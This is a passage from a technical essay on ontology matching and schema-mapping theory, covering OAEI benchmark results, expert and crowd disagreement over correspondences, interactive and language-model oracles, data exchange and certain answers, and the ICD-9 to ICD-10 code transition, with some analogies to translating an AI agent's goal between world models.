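To measure recall, the researchers added 780 false links, one at a time, between 40 randomly chosen names, such as those for Paris and strawberries. Of these links, 93% scored above 0.99. Real errors are often harder to find because they connect closely related things. In the Obama set, 26 links wrongly equated distinct things, such as Obama, his presidency and his Senate career. Only two of these links scored above 0.99.

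### How errors grow when links are combined

Those 26 wrong links led to thousands of false matches. The researchers could identify 338 names in the Obama set, which referred to eight different things. Only 0.18% of the 14,613 links between these names were wrong. But together the links imply that all 338 names refer to the same thing. Of the 56,953 pairs of names this matches, 21,961 (39%) are wrong.

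The two links with an error degree above 0.99 account for most of the wrong pairs. They joined a group of 270 names, nearly all for Obama himself, to a group of 68 for his presidency and the transition to it. That created 270 × 68 = 18,360 pairs, all but 21 of them wrong. Removing the two links raised the share of correct pairs from 61.4% to 90.6%. Removing every link with an error degree above 0.4 left only correct pairs, but deleted 795 correct links and lost 80% of the correct pairs.

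Errors also build up along a simple chain of links. If each link is right with probability p and errors are independent, all n links are right with probability pⁿ. The 2020 paper cites three estimates of the share of owl:sameAs links that are wrong: 2.8%, 4% and possibly one in five. The table shows the probability that a whole chain is right under each estimate.

| Share of wrong links | 1 link | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links |
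|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 4% | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The same calculation applies to an agent that replaces its world model several times and translates its goal from each model to the next. Suppose every alignment in the chain had the recall of 0.931 that Matcha reached on the anatomy task, and a term in the goal had a counterpart in every new model. The probability that the term was still translated correctly would be 0.931⁵ ≈ 0.70 after five replacements and about 0.49 after ten.

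In practice the errors would not be independent. Matchers tend to fail on the same difficult terms each time, so easy terms would last longer than independent errors would imply, and difficult ones would be lost early. The agent could instead keep its original ontology and match each new model directly to it. Errors would then not accumulate across translations, but the matcher would have to connect two models that differ more with every replacement.

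## The conference ontologies: disagreement and the use of expert answers

Precision and recall treat the reference alignment as correct, but people who judge the same correspondences often disagree. The OAEI's conference task is good for studying this disagreement because most researchers are familiar with conferences. Its seven small ontologies (21 pairs) describe things like papers, reviewers and social events.

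### What 13 experts thought of the reference

The reference alignments for this task began as the majority opinion of three evaluators, and every correspondence in them has a confidence of 1. In *Conference v2.0* (2014), Cheatham and Hitzler tested whether other experts agreed. They collected 757 correspondences from the reference alignments and from matchers' output, but the experts declined to judge so many. The researchers therefore kept only the reference correspondences that at least one of 15 good matchers had missed. This left 168 of the 309, and the other 141 were simple cases of equal names.

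Thirteen people who knew both ontologies and academic conferences took part. For each of the 168 correspondences, they saw the two names and the related axioms in plain English, and judged, yes or no, whether the names meant the same thing. A majority accepted 106 and rejected 62. They split seven to six on 40 and were unanimous on only nine. They accepted all nine, most of which had nearly identical names, such as "has a review" and "hasReview".

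Three pairs from the same two ontologies show how opinions varied. Eleven of the 13 experts matched "WelcomeTalk" with "Welcome address", nine matched "SocialEvent" with "Social program", and five matched "Attendee" with "Delegate". The last two pairs are easy to dispute because a social programme usually contains several social events, and "delegate" can mean anyone who attends or only someone who represents an institution.

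Cheatham and Hitzler don't regard this disagreement as a sign of error, because people use alignments for different purposes. For example, treating attendees as delegates would do no harm in a search for someone's name, but it could matter a great deal if the conference rules give every delegate a vote.

### Why raters disagree

In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2011), Tordai, van Ossenbruggen and colleagues asked five raters to explain their decisions aloud as they judged correspondences. One of the three experiments used an art and architecture thesaurus (AAT) and WordNet, a large database of English words. The other two used GTT and Brinkman, lists of subject headings from the Dutch Royal Library. Raters chose among seven answers: exact match, close match, broader, narrower, related, unrelated and not sure. The researchers also grouped these into two categories, "equivalent" (exact or close)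 and "not equivalent".

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Vocabularies and matching method | Pairs judged | Agreement, 7 answers | Kappa, 7 answers | Agreement, 2 categories | Kappa, 2 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAT and WordNet, by name | 74 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
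| GTT and Brinkman, by shared books | 70 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| GTT and Brinkman, by name | 75 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

In the last experiment, raters agreed 95% of the time on the two categories, but kappa was only 0.51. This implies that chance agreement was about 90%, which would occur if every rater put about 95% of the pairs in the same category. The raters therefore agreed on the many easy pairs but much less on the few unusual ones.

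Clearer definitions of the answers helped raters distinguish the kinds of relation, but not decide whether two concepts were equivalent. In an earlier experiment with AAT and WordNet, the same group had measured a kappa of 0.36 for seven answers and 0.67 for two categories. After they improved the definitions, kappa rose to 0.56 for the seven answers but stayed at 0.67 for the two categories.

One example in the instructions is a blowgun, which one vocabulary lists as a weapon and another as a conduit, or tube. Whether these are the same concept depends on whether the user cares about what a blowgun does or how it is built. Tordai and colleagues also cite Halpin and colleagues, who studied identity links on the web and found a kappa of only 0.16. Halpin's group concluded that raters couldn't say whether two things were the same because they didn't know how anyone would use the answer. The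 designers of an AI system would at least know what the goal is for, but they might still disagree about it.

### Scoring matchers against the votes

Cheatham and Hitzler turned the experts' votes into a graded reference, in which each correspondence's confidence is the share of experts who accepted it. The experts judged only correspondences already in the reference, so their votes could lower a confidence but not add correspondences the original evaluators had missed.

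The OAEI uses the graded reference in two ways. The discrete method counts a correspondence as correct if its reference confidence is at least 0.5 and as wrong otherwise. The continuous method gives partial credit. If the reference confidence is b and the matcher's is s, the matcher gets b × s of a true positive. If s is higher than b, the difference counts as a false positive, and if s is lower, it counts as a false negative. In an OAEI example with b = 0.85 and s = 0.40, the matcher gets 0.34 of a true positive and 0.45 of a false negative. A matcher that assigns a confidence of 1 to "Attendee" meaning "Delegate" gets 0.38 of a true positive and 0.62 of a false positive.

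The table shows the F-measures that Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report for 2025. "Sharp" is the original reference, with every confidence set to 1.

| Matcher | Sharp | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| LogMap | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Matcha | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Agent-OM | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| MDMapper | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| LogMapLt | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
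| LSMatch | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The gap between the best and worst matchers shrinks from 11 points to 4. Under the discrete method, LSMatch's precision stays at 0.88, but its recall rises from 0.42 to 0.53 because most experts rejected many of the correspondences it had missed. Much of ALIN's lead over LSMatch under the sharp reference therefore came from correspondences that most experts did not accept.

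The continuous method can also penalise a cautious matcher. In 2013, LogMap and another matcher, YAM++, fell from the top three of 15 systems to the bottom three under this method. Both often gave confidences of only 0.5 to 0.75 to pairs with identical names, even though nearly everyone would accept those pairs.

### How LogMap and ALIN choose their questions

Some matchers send questions to an expert during matching. An expert's time is expensive, so these matchers have to select a small number of useful questions.

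LogMap queries the expert only after it has found candidate mappings. It sends the expert those it flags as uncertain, either because of their pattern of similarity scores or because they help make a class unsatisfiable. The expert's answers can remove candidates but not add them.

ALIN uses each answer to decide what to ask next. da Silva, Revoredo and colleagues (2025), in *ALIN Results for OAEI 2025*, describe the procedure:

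1. ALIN selects pairs of classes with similar names. It accepts some immediately if a dictionary or a specialised ontology lists the names as synonyms.
2. It sets aside pairs whose similarity scores all fall below a threshold, which is 0.9 for the conference task.
3. It shows the remaining pairs to the expert, starting with the most similar.
4. After each "yes", it drops any candidates that conflict with the accepted pair, such as a second counterpart for the same class. It also adds candidates for the properties of the two classes and brings back any pairs of their subclasses that it had set aside.
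5. It continues until there are no undecided pairs.

If the expert confirms that "Paper" in one ontology means "Article" in another, ALIN can then prompt the expert to judge whether the two classes' properties match and whether "Short paper" corresponds to "Brief article". ALIN may have set that last pair aside earlier because the names are too different.

### What happens when the expert is wrong

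The OAEI's interactive track replaces the expert with a program that looks up each answer in the sharp reference and gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate. A matcher can show this oracle up to three related correspondences in one request. The organisers ran each matcher ten times at each error rate and averaged the results. These are the F-measures for 2025:

| Oracle | ALIN, conference | LogMap, conference | ALIN, anatomy | LogMap, anatomy |
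|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated expert | 0.665 | 0.686 | 0.913 | 0.880 |
| 0% errors | 0.790 | 0.723 | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| 10% errors | 0.708 | 0.700 | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| 20% errors | 0.635 | 0.683 | 0.887 | 0.881 |
| 30% errors | 0.574 | 0.680 | 0.865 | 0.873 |

With a simulated expert that makes no errors, ALIN gains more than 12 points on the conference task and LogMap gains about four. When the expert's error rate is 30%, ALIN scores nine points lower than it does without the expert, and LogMap scores less than one point lower.

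ALIN's scores in the first row, however, were obtained with ChatGPT's help. In 2025, da Silva and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the questions in the non-interactive version. On the conference task, its answers were about as useful as those of an oracle with an error rate between 10% and 20%. A year earlier, the non-interactive version ran without any answers and scored 0.599 on the same task. ALIN therefore does slightly worse with an oracle that has a 30% error rate than with no oracle.

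Wrong "yes" answers cause most of this damage because most of the candidates ALIN asks about are wrong. The published figures imply that only about 12 in 100 are correct on the conference task. The table shows what happens to 100 such candidates at each error rate.

| Error rate | Correct pairs accepted | Wrong pairs accepted | Correct pairs rejected | Share of "yes" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
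| 0% | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| 10% | 10.8 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 20% | 9.6 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 35% |
| 30% | 8.4 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 24% |

When an expert is right nine times out of ten, nearly half of the "yes" answers here are wrong, but almost all of the "no" answers are correct. ALIN's results show the same pattern. As the expert's error rate rises from 0% to 30%, ALIN's precision falls from 0.903 to 0.537, while its recall falls only from 0.703 to 0.618. A wrong "yes" can also lead ALIN to drop the correct counterpart and to ask the expert about the properties and subclasses of two unrelated classes.

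LogMap loses less because it relies on the oracle less. On the conference task, it queries the oracle about 246 candidates, of which about 20% are correct, compared with ALIN's 554.

Having a second expert check the "yes" answers would guard against accepting wrong pairs and take little extra work. At an error rate of 10%, the second expert would check only about 20 of the 100 pairs. If the two experts' errors were independent, the number of wrong pairs accepted would fall from 8.8 to 0.9, and the number of correct pairs accepted from 10.8 to 9.7. Real experts' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because some pairs are difficult for everyone.

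Error rates of 20% or 30% are also plausible by the track's own standard. By majority verdict, Cheatham and Hitzler's 13 experts rejected 62 of the 168 correspondences in the sharp reference, or 37%. The interactive track would count all of these as wrong "no" answers, even if the experts were right and the reference was wrong. Its simulated oracle also makes errors at random, so it cannot represent experts who have a consistent but different view of what "delegate" means.

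### Language models as oracles

Lushnei and colleagues replaced the expert with a language model, which judged only the correspondences that LogMap was uncertain about. They tested GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Google's Gemini Flash, each with six kinds of prompt, on nine biomedical tasks that included the anatomy task. The best combination was Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt in ordinary sentences that gave each class's name, synonyms and parent class, and asked whether the two classes meant the same thing.

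On average, this oracle accepted 82% of the correct correspondences and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. LogMap's automatic decisions accepted 85% of the correct ones but rejected only 24% of the wrong ones. The model's accuracy varied widely between tasks. It accepted 94% of the correct correspondences and rejected 88% of the wrong ones on one disease task, but it accepted only 48% of the correct ones between the anatomy ontology FMA and the clinical terminology SNOMED.

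The model's answers raised LogMap's average F-measure only from 0.737 to 0.749. Precision rose by four points, while recall fell by about one. On most tasks, the result was close to that of a simulated oracle with a 20% error rate.

About half of the uncertain correspondences in these tasks were correct, so wrong "yes" answers did less harm than they would on the conference task. If the model made errors at the same rates on ALIN's conference candidates, about 70% of its "yes" answers would be wrong.

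The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with two of the Gemini models. This suggests that the models' errors are mostly systematic, in which case asking the same model again would help much less than asking a second person. The models cost one to four cents per 1,000 questions. They date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may be more accurate.

### Asking a crowd

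Cheatham and Hitzler also put their 168 questions to 40 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. This took less than two days and cost $134.40. The workers' votes were very similar to the experts' votes, including on disputed pairs. The workers' votes had an F-measure of 0.91 on these questions when scored against the graded reference with the continuous method. A crowd may do less well on subjects that need specialised knowledge.

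The researchers then tested whether selecting the best workers would improve the result. They picked ten who agreed with the experts on at least eight of the nine unanimous questions. On the disputed pairs, these ten did about as well as ten workers chosen at random.

This is a problem for a newer proposal, *Crowd-OM* (2027), by Qiang, Wang and Taylor. Their system mixes questions with known answers, called seed pairs, into each person's task. The share a person gets right becomes a weight τ between 0 and 1. For each disputed pair, the system computes

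score = (1/N) × Σ d × τ

Here N is the number of people, and d is 1 for "equivalent" and 0 for "not equivalent". The system accepts the pair if the score is above 0.5.

The formula divides by the number of people instead of the sum of their weights, which makes acceptance harder. Suppose five experts each have a weight of 0.9 and five other people each have a weight of 0.3. If all the experts accept a pair and the others reject it, the score is 5 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.45, so the system rejects it. Dividing this way reduces the number of wrong "yes" answers but can overrule a unanimous group of experts.

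Qiang and colleagues tested the system on 45 OAEI datasets with 100 simulated people. Weighting improved the results most when 10% to 60% of these people were experts. But the researchers assumed that non-experts are wrong more often than right, which favours any method that discounts their votes. They also assumed that people do equally well on seed pairs and disputed ones. They acknowledge that this second assumption may not hold, and the Mechanical Turk result suggests that it doesn't.

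Crowd-OM also lets people change their answers, since the right answer can depend on context. For example, "NCI" usually means the National Cancer Institute, but in Australian research it often means the National Computational Infrastructure.

Better explanations may also improve people's answers. Cotovio, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Context-Aware Models Improve Expert Validation in Ontology Matching*, gave 12 people a tool that shows which evidence contributed to each proposed match. Most preferred it to more traditional tools, and the best performers worked faster without losing accuracy. How much each person benefited seemed to depend more on their way of working than on their knowledge of the subject.

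### When confidence scores mislead

A matcher's confidence scores could help people decide which correspondences to check, but only if the scores are informative. Five of the seven matchers in the 2025 conference task gave every correspondence a confidence of 1. Scores that vary can also mislead. In the circular economy track, Matcha returned 39 correct correspondences and 222 wrong ones, with weights from 0.6 to 1, and some of the wrong ones had the top weight.

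Matcha's lower scores did help identify wrong correspondences. All its correct ones had weights of at least 0.93, so removing everything below that level eliminated 178 wrong ones and raised the F-measure from 0.255 to 0.61. But in this track, LogMap's lowest weight, 0.5, was better evidence of a match than a 1 from Matcha. Most of the correspondences LogMap weighted at 0.5 were correct, so removing them would have made its result worse.

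A user who has no reference alignment for setting such cut-offs could ask an expert to judge a few correspondences at each confidence level. Even a small sample of Matcha's highest-weighted correspondences would have exposed the problem.

Matchers that consult experts usually don't take such samples. LogMap refers only uncertain correspondences to an expert, and ALIN accepts some synonyms without review, so the expert may never see a confident mistake. An agent that consulted its designers only when it was unsure might likewise not ask about a word such as "event" if the word kept its spelling in the new world model but changed its meaning.

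## Concepts with no single counterpart: translation by rules

An expert can judge whether two terms match, but some terms have no match at all. One conference ontology may have the class "AcceptedPaper" where another has only papers and decisions. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues write the link between them like this:

AcceptedPaper ≡ Paper ⊓ ∃hasDecision.Acceptance

In words, an accepted paper in the first ontology is a paper in the second with at least one acceptance among its decisions. This is a complex correspondence that serves as a rule for translating statements from one ontology into the other. The diamond system needs such a rule too, because no single term in its nuclear model means "carbon atom".

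### How well programs find the rules

Complex correspondences are common. For three conference ontologies, OAEI's *Complex track* lists 78 simple correspondences and 79 complex ones. For two ontologies of geoscience data from the GeoLink project, it lists 19 simple and 48 complex.

These rules are hard to find because there are so many possible expressions. If the second ontology has 100 classes and 50 properties, a class in the first has 100 possible simple counterparts, but there are 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 expressions of the form "class X with a property Y whose value is a Z". Some rules need even longer expressions.

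Matcha was the only matcher to enter the 2025 contest on the conference ontologies without instances, where people check the results by hand. None of its complex correspondences was correct. They all combined terms with "and", and some joined a class directly to a property, as in "Paper and hasDecision", which the track's alignment language doesn't allow. Part of the failure was therefore in the form of the correspondences.

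On the other datasets, the organisers give partial credit. One measure turns the proposed rule and the correct one into graphs and counts the edits needed to get from one to the other. A second does something similar with trees. For these tasks, whose ontologies have instances, the table compares Matcha with CANARD, a system from the 2020 campaign that the organisers kept as a baseline.

| Task | Matcha, graphs | Matcha, trees | CANARD, graphs | CANARD, trees |
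|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference: cmt and conference | 0.431 | 0.000 | 0.352 | 0.277 |
| Conference: cmt and ekaw | 0.404 | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.297 |
| Conference: conference and ekaw | 0.591 | 0.000 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| GeoLink | 0.301 | 0.003 | 0.467 | 0.258 |
| Records of the slave trade | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.078 | 0.189 |

Matcha's output for the third task is more than half right by the graph measure but worthless by the other. One possible reason is that the graph measure also gives credit for simple correspondences.

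Partial credit is a poor measure of a rule that will define a goal. The rule "paper that has a decision" would score well because it lacks only one class from the correct rule, but it counts every rejected paper as accepted.

The track's newest dataset contains more than 15,000 biomedical definitions that each draw on several ontologies. For example, the definition of "decreased circulating cortisol level" combines a term for the hormone from an ontology of chemicals with a term for the decrease from an ontology of traits. Matcha was the only system with results on this dataset, with graph scores between 0.465 and 0.554. CMOMgen, a 2025 method, uses a language model to write such definitions, guided by examples of common patterns. It was not part of the 2025 campaign, so the track's results can't be used to compare it with Matcha.

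### When the closest term is broader or only overlaps

If no exact rule is available, a matcher can still report that one term is broader or narrower than another, or that the two overlap. The OAEI's Beyond Equivalence track tested this for the first time in 2025, partly with the schemes companies use to classify products. For one pair, GPC and UNSPSC, only 255 of the 19,620 reference correspondences are equivalences, and 17,738 are overlaps.

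The usual F-measure gives no credit for a nearly correct relation, so the organisers added a relation-aware version. According to OAEI, this version turns an alignment into sets that list, for each class, the classes it covers in the other scheme. If "hot drinks" should cover coffee, tea and cocoa, but the matcher's alignment covers only coffee and tea, the precision for that class is 1, the recall is 2/3 and the F-measure is 0.8. The final score averages over all classes.

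Even so, the best matcher on the product schemes, MDMapper, averaged only 12.7%, and LogMap averaged 8.6%. MDMapper scored 39.5% on one pair of schemes, ETIM and eClass, and averaged about 6% on the other four pairs. Nearly two-thirds of the reference correspondences between ETIM and eClass are equivalences. OAEI points out that most of the matchers do little to find other relations, so these scores partly reflect what their developers built them for.

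*AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a matcher that looks for an equivalent class and, if there is none, for the most specific broader class. The program retrieves the five classes with the most similar names and uses a language model to check whether one of them is equivalent. If the model finds one, it compares that class with its closest parent and child to check that the level of detail is right. Otherwise, the model looks for a broader class among the five, then among their parents, and then among their grandparents.

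To create test cases, Song and colleagues took pairs of equivalent classes and deleted one class of each pair from its ontology. The correct answer was then the deleted class's parent. The table shows the share of correct answers with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, when the program was not told in advance which kind of answer was correct.

| Task | Equivalent class exists | Only a broader class exists |
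|---|---|---|
| Diseases (NCIT–DOID) | 0.944 | 0.513 |
| Body parts (SNOMED–FMA) | 0.957 | 0.354 |
| Drugs (SNOMED–NCIT) | 0.981 | 0.378 |
| Food (HeLiS–FoodOn) | 0.753 | 0.174 |

Climbing the hierarchy accounts for much of the success with broader classes. Without it, accuracy on body parts fell from 0.354 to 0.148, probably because a parent's name often shares little with the missing class's name. Larger models did not help much, although none of the tested models is newer than 2025. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.320 on the body-part task.

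The test also marks an answer wrong if it is one level too broad, even if the statement is true. This strictness makes sense for goals. Every diamond is a crystal, but so is every grain of salt, so a system that replaced "diamond" with "crystal" in its goal could fill its warehouse with salt.

### Translating data by a rule that leaves something open

Suppose people have found the right rule and checked it. Under this rule, every accepted paper has an acceptance decision, but the old ontology has no concept of a decision. A program that translates the old data therefore can't determine which decision each paper received, or whether two papers share one.

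Database researchers met this problem while building Clio, a prototype at IBM that turns correspondences between schemas into rules for moving data. Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2005), in *Data exchange*, worked out a theory of what such a program should produce and which questions its output can answer. Its rules are source-to-target dependencies, which have the form "if the old database contains this, the new one must contain that". In symbols:

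φ(x) → ∃y ψ(x, y)

Here φ is a condition on the old data, ψ is a condition on the new data, and y stands for things that must exist but that the rule doesn't identify.

Take a conference with three accepted papers, P1, P2 and P3. The old system has a list of accepted papers and a file of acceptance letters, which contains letter 17 for P1 and letter 18 for P2. There are two rules:

- If a paper is on the accepted list, the new database has some decision on that paper, and the decision is an acceptance.
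- If the file contains a letter for a paper, the new database has a decision on that paper with the letter's number, and the decision is an acceptance.

A procedure called the chase applies the rules to the old data one at a time. Where a rule requires something that it doesn't identify, the chase invents a placeholder, or labelled null. If it starts with the accepted list, it produces these five records:

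| Paper | Acceptance decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | N1 (unknown) | accepted list |
| P2 | N2 (unknown) | accepted list |
| P3 | N3 (unknown) | accepted list |
| P1 | 17 | letter |
| P2 | 18 | letter |

The null N1 may stand for decision 17 or for a different decision. If the chase starts with the letters instead, it needs only three records. P1 and P2 already have decisions when it reaches the list, so only P3 needs a null.

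Many other databases also satisfy the rules. In one, decision 17 accepts both P1 and P3. Another contains a hundred more papers that were not in the old system. Fagin and colleagues call every database that satisfies the rules a solution, and they call a solution universal if it contains no information beyond what the rules require. Formally, a solution U is universal if, for every other solution S, the nulls in U can be replaced with values so that all of U's records appear in S. Both results of the chase are universal. The database in which decision 17 accepts P3 is not, because P3's decision has a different number in other solutions.

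A question about the new database may have different answers in different solutions. Fagin and colleagues therefore accept only the certain answers, which are the answers that hold in every solution. Here are four questions about the example:

- Which papers have an acceptance? P1, P2 and P3 are all certain answers.
- Does one decision accept both P1 and P3? This isn't certain, because it is true in some solutions and false in others.
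- Do P1 and P3 have different decisions? This isn't certain either, for the same reason.
- Are there at least two acceptances? This is certain, because 17 and 18 are different decisions in every solution. "At least three" isn't, because decision 17 or 18 might also cover P3.

For questions like the first two, which use only "and", "or" and "there is", a program can run the question on any universal solution and discard answers that contain nulls. This shortcut fails for the third question. In the five records above, N3 and 17 are different symbols, so a program that compared them would wrongly report that the decisions differ. Fagin and colleagues found an efficient method for questions with one "is different from" in each alternative. They proved that when an alternative has two, finding the certain answers can be coNP-complete, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP.

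The new database may also have its own constraints. If it allows each paper only one decision, the chase replaces N1 with 17 and N2 with 18, and three decisions remain. If the file held two letters for P1, numbered 17 and 19, the chase would have to treat two known numbers as equal, so it would stop and report that no solution exists. Every statement would then count as certain, since there would be no solution in which it is false, just as every statement follows from a contradictory merged ontology.

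Some constraints keep the chase running forever. A schema might require every department to have a manager, every manager to be an employee and every employee to belong to a department. If a manager's department is unknown, the chase adds a new department, then a new manager for it, and so on. Fagin and colleagues show that the chase finishes in polynomial time if the constraints are weakly acyclic, a condition that excludes such loops.

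The diamond system's rule would work the same way. For every carbon atom in the old model, the new model has a nucleus with six protons and some number of neutrons. The chase would enter the number of neutrons as a null. It is then certain that the nucleus has six protons, but not whether it is carbon-12 or carbon-14.

### Counts and sums

The diamond-measuring routine counts atoms, and many other goals are also counts or sums. If the number differs between solutions, no single number is a certain answer. A program can instead report the lowest and highest values, as Arenas (2003) proposed for inconsistent databases.

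Such a range gives little information when it covers all solutions. The conference has at least two acceptances, but the number has no upper limit, because a solution may contain any number of decisions that were not in the old system.

Foto Afrati and Phokion Kolaitis proposed a narrower set of possibilities in 2008. They start with the version of the chase that applies each rule everywhere it fits, even where an existing record already satisfies it, which here gives the five records above. Each possibility is either these five records or the result of merging nulls with other entries, provided that every merged record is already among the five. N1 can merge with 17 because "P1, 17" is in the table, but N3 can't because no record links 17 to P3. There are therefore three, four or five acceptances. If each brings in a €100 fee, the total is between €300 and €500. Gottlob, Pichler and Savenkov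 report in *Normalization and Optimization of Schema Mappings* (2009) that Afrati and Kolaitis showed how to answer the most important questions of this kind in polynomial time.

The narrower range depends on the assumption that nothing exists beyond what the rules require. That may be reasonable for a conference's own records, but not for a goal about the world, which contains many carbon atoms that the old model never recorded.

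The range can also depend on how the rules are worded. Suppose the first rule said "the new database has some acceptance on that paper, and it has some acceptance on that paper". The repetition adds nothing logically, but the chase would create two nulls for each paper on the list instead of one, giving eight records and widening the range from 3–5 to 3–8. Gottlob and colleagues give a similar example about university lectures, in which a redundant condition changes the answer to a question. To avoid this, they rewrite every set of rules in a standard form that has no redundant parts and is unique except for variable names. Kolaitis and Spezzano (2013), in *The semantics of aggregate queries in data exchange revisited*, instead keep only what is common to the answers under all logically equivalent versions of the rules.

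Doubtful matches between records can also produce a range. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Aggregate Queries over Integrated Datasets* (2023) describes a method that weights each possible pair of records by the amount the pair would add to the count or sum. The method then finds the permitted matchings with the smallest and largest total weight.

### What a range settles between two options

Suppose a program has to maximise the number of acceptances and can choose among four plans for the conference. The old records don't show whether a letter and an entry on the accepted list refer to the same decision or to separate ones. For simplicity, assume the answer is the same for every paper.

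| Plan | Same decision | Separate decisions | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: three papers on the list, two letters | 3 | 5 | 3–5 |
| B: the same, plus a fourth paper without a letter | 4 | 6 | 4–6 |
| C: four papers on the list, no letters | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D: six papers on the list, no letters | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The ranges are enough to show that plan D is better than plan A, since the lowest value for D is above the highest value for A.

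The ranges for A and B overlap, but B is still better because it has one more acceptance whichever way the records work. Comparing only each plan's lowest and highest values hides this, so a program that compares plans should calculate the difference between them under each possibility.

The rules don't determine whether plan A or plan C is better. Plan C is better if the letters record the same decisions as the list, and plan A is better if they record separate decisions.

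Probabilities could decide between A and C. Gal, Martinez and colleagues (2009), in *Aggregate Query Answering under Uncertain Schema Mappings*, consider mappings with probabilities attached and offer three kinds of answer, namely a range, a full distribution and an expected value. They also distinguish between cases in which one mapping holds for the whole table and cases in which it may vary from row to row. If there is an 80% chance that a letter and a list entry refer to the same decision, plan A has the following distribution:

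| Acceptances under plan A | One answer for all papers | Independent answer for each paper |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Expected value | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Plan C has four acceptances for sure, so it has the higher expected value. But this depends on the 80% chance, and plan A would have the higher expected value if that chance were below 50%. Matchers can't simply supply this number, since their confidence scores aren't probabilities.

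In the conference example, the missing information is a fact that somebody who worked in the old office could supply. The diamond goal can also be missing a fact. If it excludes carbon-14 and nobody has measured a stone's isotopes, the number of atoms that count may be anything from zero to all of them, and measuring the isotopes would give the exact number. But no measurement settles whether carbon-14 should count, so a probability for each version of the goal would have to be the probability that the designers want that version.

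### When a translation loses nothing

An agent might avoid choosing between versions by keeping its old goal and translating each state of the new model back into the old terms. This requires a reversible mapping. Fagin (2006), in *Inverting Schema Mappings*, defines an inverse as a second mapping that, applied after the first, leaves the data unchanged. This definition is hard to make precise because one old database may have many solutions, and one new database may be a solution for many old ones.

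Slides by Jorge Pérez (*The Inverse*) give three simple mappings that have no inverse, which in conference terms would be:

- The rules copy the papers but drop their authors.
- The rules copy a list of papers and a list of reviewers, but not who reviewed what.
- The rules put papers accepted as talks and papers accepted as posters on a single list of accepted papers.

The third mapping becomes invertible if the new database also keeps separate lists of talks and posters. The inverse must use those lists, because treating every accepted paper as a talk would misclassify the posters.

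A mapping can have an inverse only if no two old databases have the same set of solutions, a condition known as the unique-solutions property. If two did, it would be impossible to tell from the new data which of them it came from.

The two rules about lists and letters fail this test. Suppose one old database has a letter for P1 but leaves P1 off the accepted list, and another has both the letter and the list entry. Both have the same solutions, because the letter already guarantees the acceptance that the list entry requires. Fagin's definition allows the old databases to be restricted to a particular class, which solves the problem if the old office never sent a letter without putting the paper on the list. The mapping then has an inverse, because a program can restore the list from the papers with acceptances and the file from the decisions with known numbers.

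The unique-solutions property doesn't guarantee an inverse. An inverse is also impossible if every solution for one old database is a solution for another that contains records the first lacks. A program working backwards from such a solution could not determine whether to restore those records.

A mapping to a more detailed model can often meet these conditions, because the new model includes the old distinctions. For instance, several new medical codes may replace one old code, which can still be recovered if no other old code shares them. The rule from carbon atoms to six-proton nuclei is similar. The reverse translation turns a nucleus with six protons and its electrons into a carbon atom regardless of its number of neutrons, so the old goal would count carbon-14. Nobody would have decided that it should, and it would be counted only because the old model has no neutrons.

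An inverse also guarantees a correct result only for data translated from the old model. The new model can describe states that no old state translates into, such as a hot plasma in which carbon nuclei have lost their electrons. The old model has only whole atoms, so two inverses could both restore the old data exactly and still give different numbers of carbon atoms for the plasma.

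## From ICD-9 to ICD-10: translating payment rules and patient definitions

On 1 October 2015, US hospitals and doctors changed the codes they use to record diagnoses. The old set, ICD-9-CM, was the American version of the ninth International Classification of Diseases and had about 14,500 codes. Its successor, ICD-10-CM, has about 70,000. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, found that 99.8% of the diagnoses in insurance claims for October 2015 already used the new codes.

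Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, used ICD-9 codes to decide what to pay for a hospital stay, and researchers used them to select patients with a particular disease. Experts had to rewrite these payment rules and patient definitions in ICD-10 codes without changing their effect. This is closer to translating a goal than most matching tasks are, because a payment rule must work for every future patient as well as for the old records.

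### The General Equivalence Mappings

The official aid was a pair of tables called the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs), which CDC's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018) explains in detail. The forward table has an entry for every ICD-9 code and lists its plausible translations in ICD-10. The backward table does the same for every ICD-10 code. This is the forward entry for microscopic hematuria, which is blood in the urine that only a microscope can detect:

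| ICD-9 code | ICD-10 code | Meaning of the ICD-10 code | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 599.72 | R31.1 | Benign essential microscopic hematuria | 10000 |
| 599.72 | R31.21 | Asymptomatic microscopic hematuria | 10000 |
| 599.72 | R31.29 | Other microscopic hematuria | 10000 |

The first digit of the flags is 1 if the translation is approximate. The second is 1 if the code has no match, and the third is 1 if the translation needs several codes together. The last two digits show which codes to combine.

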